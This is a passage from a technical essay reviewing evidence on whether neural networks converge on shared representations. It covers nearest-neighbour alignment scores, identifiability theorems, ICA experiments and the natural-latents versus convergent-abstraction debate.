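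The correction shuffles which caption belongs to which image, recomputes the score many times, and takes the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, τ. A score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the correction takes the same maximum after each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Better models agreed more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Two of their five vision families were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, so its agreement with language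 models did not arise independently.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 inputs are too few to test fine structure, because two models may pick the same neighbour when nothing closer is available. When they ran the same queries on a collection of 15 million candidates, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between models of the same modality persisted. The score across modalities remained stable, however, when k, the number of neighbours compared, was set to 1% of the collection's size.

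Two models that each picked ten neighbours at random from the same 74 candidates would score 0.135, so the original result could reflect quite coarse categories. A score of 0.008 would correspond to a shared pool of 1,250 out of 15 million candidates, a much smaller fraction, so for at least some inputs the models agree on finer distinctions than broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with language ability levelled off for recent models, and that richer captions did not produce agreement on fine detail. They cite evidence that networks can agree functionally even when their internal representations do not match. This evidence weakens the argument from grafting and merging.

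They suspect the agreement that survives calibration is the same coarse overlap, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the criteria for agreement in a lattice and attribute the conflicting findings to the criteria's different positions in it.

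### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Even perfect agreement would leave open whether the networks had found the true latents. Nelson and colleagues define both kinds of identifiability with an error tolerance ε. Let f and f′ be the encoders from any two solutions that minimise the expected loss, and let H be a class of transformations such as rotations. The representation is statistically identifiable to within ε if some h in H satisfies

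‖ f(x) − h(f′(x)) ‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

It is structurally identifiable to within ε if, for every such f, some h in H satisfies

‖ h(f(x)) − u(x) ‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x,

where u(x) is the true latent. If H contains only rigid motions, such as rotations and shifts, two encoders that are each within ε of the truth are within 2ε of each other. Structural identifiability therefore implies the statistical kind, but the converse fails. With enough data, fitting a straight line to a curved relationship gives the same line every time, but the relationship is still curved.

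Their main theorem concerns agreement between runs. It splits a network into an encoder f and a remaining part g, which maps the code to the output. It assumes that every optimal run gives the same outputs, that g is smooth and one-to-one, and that the codes fill a convex region. Also, g must roughly preserve distances, multiplying those between nearby codes by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. Any two optimal runs then have codes that match after a rigid motion, with an error of at most

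ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The proof converts one run's codes into the other's by applying g and then inverting g′, which works because both runs give the same outputs. This conversion changes distances between nearby codes by a factor of at most (1 + L)², and by convexity the same bound holds for all distances. By a known theorem in geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion.

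In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than the region's diameter only if L is below about 0.0014. Few real networks are likely to meet this condition, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why runs might agree than for predicting how closely they will. Its assumptions mostly concern the network rather than how the data arose, so two runs could agree even if the data had no simple underlying latents.

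The structural identifiability result further assumes that independent, non-Gaussian latents generate the data through a process that roughly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Under these assumptions, applying linear ICA to the network's codes approximately recovers each latent, up to order and sign.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. The pairs agreed better when their decoders were constrained to distort distances less, although the constraint made reconstruction worse. The researchers also compared pretrained models that differed only in their training run. After the best linear map, the average error was 0.131 of the diameter (the distance between the two most distant codes) for two Pythia-160M language models and 0.175 for two ResNet-18 image classifiers. These errors could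 be large compared with the distance between typical neighbours.

To test whether the methods recover the true factors, they used four image datasets with known factors, and used those factors to help choose each method's settings. One score measures how well each output isolates a single factor. ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's average on this score from 0.39 to 0.65, above the best specialised method's 0.59. But on the one dataset of real photographs, ICA raised it only from 0.42 to 0.44, below the best specialised method's 0.51.

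They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of microscope images of cells. Such images vary with the laboratory plate as well as with the biology. They trained decision trees to predict from the codes whether a gene in the cells had been altered, and tested the trees on plates left out of training. The table gives the probability that the trees rank an altered sample above an unaltered one, averaged over six genes, where chance is 0.5. The last column shows how much higher this probability is when the trees use the most informative quarter of the features instead of the rest.

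| Processing of the codes | Ranking probability | Advantage of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 16% |
| Whitening | 0.72 | 33% |
| Whitening, then ICA | 0.73 | 39% |
| Whitening, then a random rotation | 0.70 | 29% |

ICA did slightly better than whitening, which is some evidence that it separates biology from differences between plates. But decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit from any rotation that concentrates useful information in a few coordinates, even if those coordinates don't match true biological factors.

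### Models that predict alike but represent differently

Real training stops short of the optimum, so one would also like to know whether models with nearly the same predictions have similar codes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that give a label y the probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x)·g(y) ).

This form covers ordinary classifiers and the final layer of language models. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, and their codes and label vectors vary in every direction, an invertible linear map relates their codes.

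Two models can make nearly the same predictions even when their codes are not linearly related. Suppose one model arranges its label vectors g(y) around a circle and places each input's code near the vector for the correct label. Another model does the same with the labels in a different order. If the label vectors are long, both models give almost all the probability to the correct label, so their predictions nearly coincide. But for suitable orders, no linear map takes one model's codes to the other's. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their codes stayed at about 0.001.

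KL divergence doesn't capture the difference because it gives little weight to labels to which both models assign low probability. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance based on log-probabilities. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the codes is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, this bound is informative only for ε below 0.25.

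They also trained classifiers with two-dimensional codes on CIFAR-10. Two of these had almost equal test losses, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The distance between the two classifiers was about 1.55, far outside the range where the bound is useful. In simpler simulations, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar codes.

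The argument that good predictors carry natural latents is less fragile, because it concerns only what information a network encodes, not how the network arranges it. In the example with reordered labels, each code still determines the correct label.

Cifuentes studies a similar problem for world models, which are systems that have hidden states and respond to actions with observations. Under certain conditions, linear and "predictive" world models with nearly the same behaviour have minimal versions with nearly the same structure. This correspondence can fail for unrestricted models. The result therefore supports convergence between networks only if they contain linear or predictive world models that meet those conditions.

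### Agreement without a natural latent

Two networks can agree perfectly on data that have no exact natural latent. In the sphere model of Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, separately trained encoders match after a rotation if both reach the optimum. Two networks can also agree on a mug's height and brightness when augmentation leaves the brightness unchanged half the time.

The choice of inputs also affects how similar two networks appear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the data passed through it. Two networks that share only a sensitivity to brightness could look very similar on photographs that differ mainly in brightness.

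Low agreement is also weak evidence against a shared natural latent. Suppose two networks both store a mug's height and width exactly, but one weights them equally and the other weights width so heavily that height hardly affects its distances. For n mugs spread evenly over a square of heights and widths, the neighbour score with k nearest neighbours is about 2√(k/(πn)), ignoring the edges. With k = 10, the score is about 0.11 for 1,024 mugs and 0.001 for 15 million. If k is instead 1% of n, the score is about 0.11 at both sizes.

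This is much like the pattern that Koepke and colleagues found, even though the two codes contain exactly the same information. The neighbour score alone therefore cannot rule out that vision and language models differ only in how they weight shared information, though the calculation does not show that they do.

### Convergence under similar pressures

The convergent abstraction hypothesis is a more modest alternative. It holds that learning systems form similar concepts when they face similar data and tasks and have similar limits on what they can represent, and that changing any of these could change the concepts. By analogy, sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes because all three had to swim fast and efficiently. Their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which lack one, evolved quite differently.

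This hypothesis treats natural latents as one of several causes of convergence, so networks can agree on a concept that is not a natural latent. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that learning pressures often reflect the structure of the world, just as separately evolved wings are similar because of the physics of flight. But these pressures can also reflect people, since photographs and web text come from human instruments and human choices about what to record. Combining many such datasets would not remove this influence.

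The difference matters if people want to rely on a concept a network has learned. If the concept matches the human one on ordinary inputs only because the two formed under similar pressures, they may diverge when a system searches for extreme examples of the concept.

### Changing the augmentation, modality or architecture

If researchers replace one augmentation with another that preserves the same natural latent, good predictors should still carry that latent. Under the convergent account, it could disappear. The closest test so far used von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes. A readout could identify the object's class from encoders trained with direct changes of hue, but often not from encoders trained with colour distortion, though neither augmentation was meant to affect the class. This counts against the idea that training finds everything the views share. It is weaker evidence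 against the theorem about good predictors, because the encoders had only eight outputs and may not have been close to the best possible predictors.

The theory of natural latents suggests that networks trained on different modalities should agree only on what both modalities determine. A photograph shows a car's pose, but a caption often does not, so poor agreement on fine detail is unsurprising. But more detailed captions should increase what the two share, and Koepke and colleagues found no fine-grained agreement even with such captions. That result fits the convergent account better, as does the higher agreement between models of the same modality. However, a model may still contain the extra detail even if it does not affect how neighbours are ranked.

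Evidence about architecture also tends to favour the convergent account. Changes that people barely notice can cause an ordinary image classifier to label an apple as a toaster. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan built classifiers that process each picture at several resolutions at once. The changes that caused these classifiers to make errors were often ones that people could interpret, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud to make it look like a mountain. Ordinary classifiers can therefore label typical photographs as people do while using a somewhat different concept. Shi and colleagues likewise find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably between independently trained models.

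None of these studies checked whether the features that changed were natural latents. One could test this more directly by training several architectures on pairs of mug images that share only the mug's height, which is then an exact natural latent. This would show whether different architectures get close enough to the optimum to encode the height, and whether they also discard the brightness.
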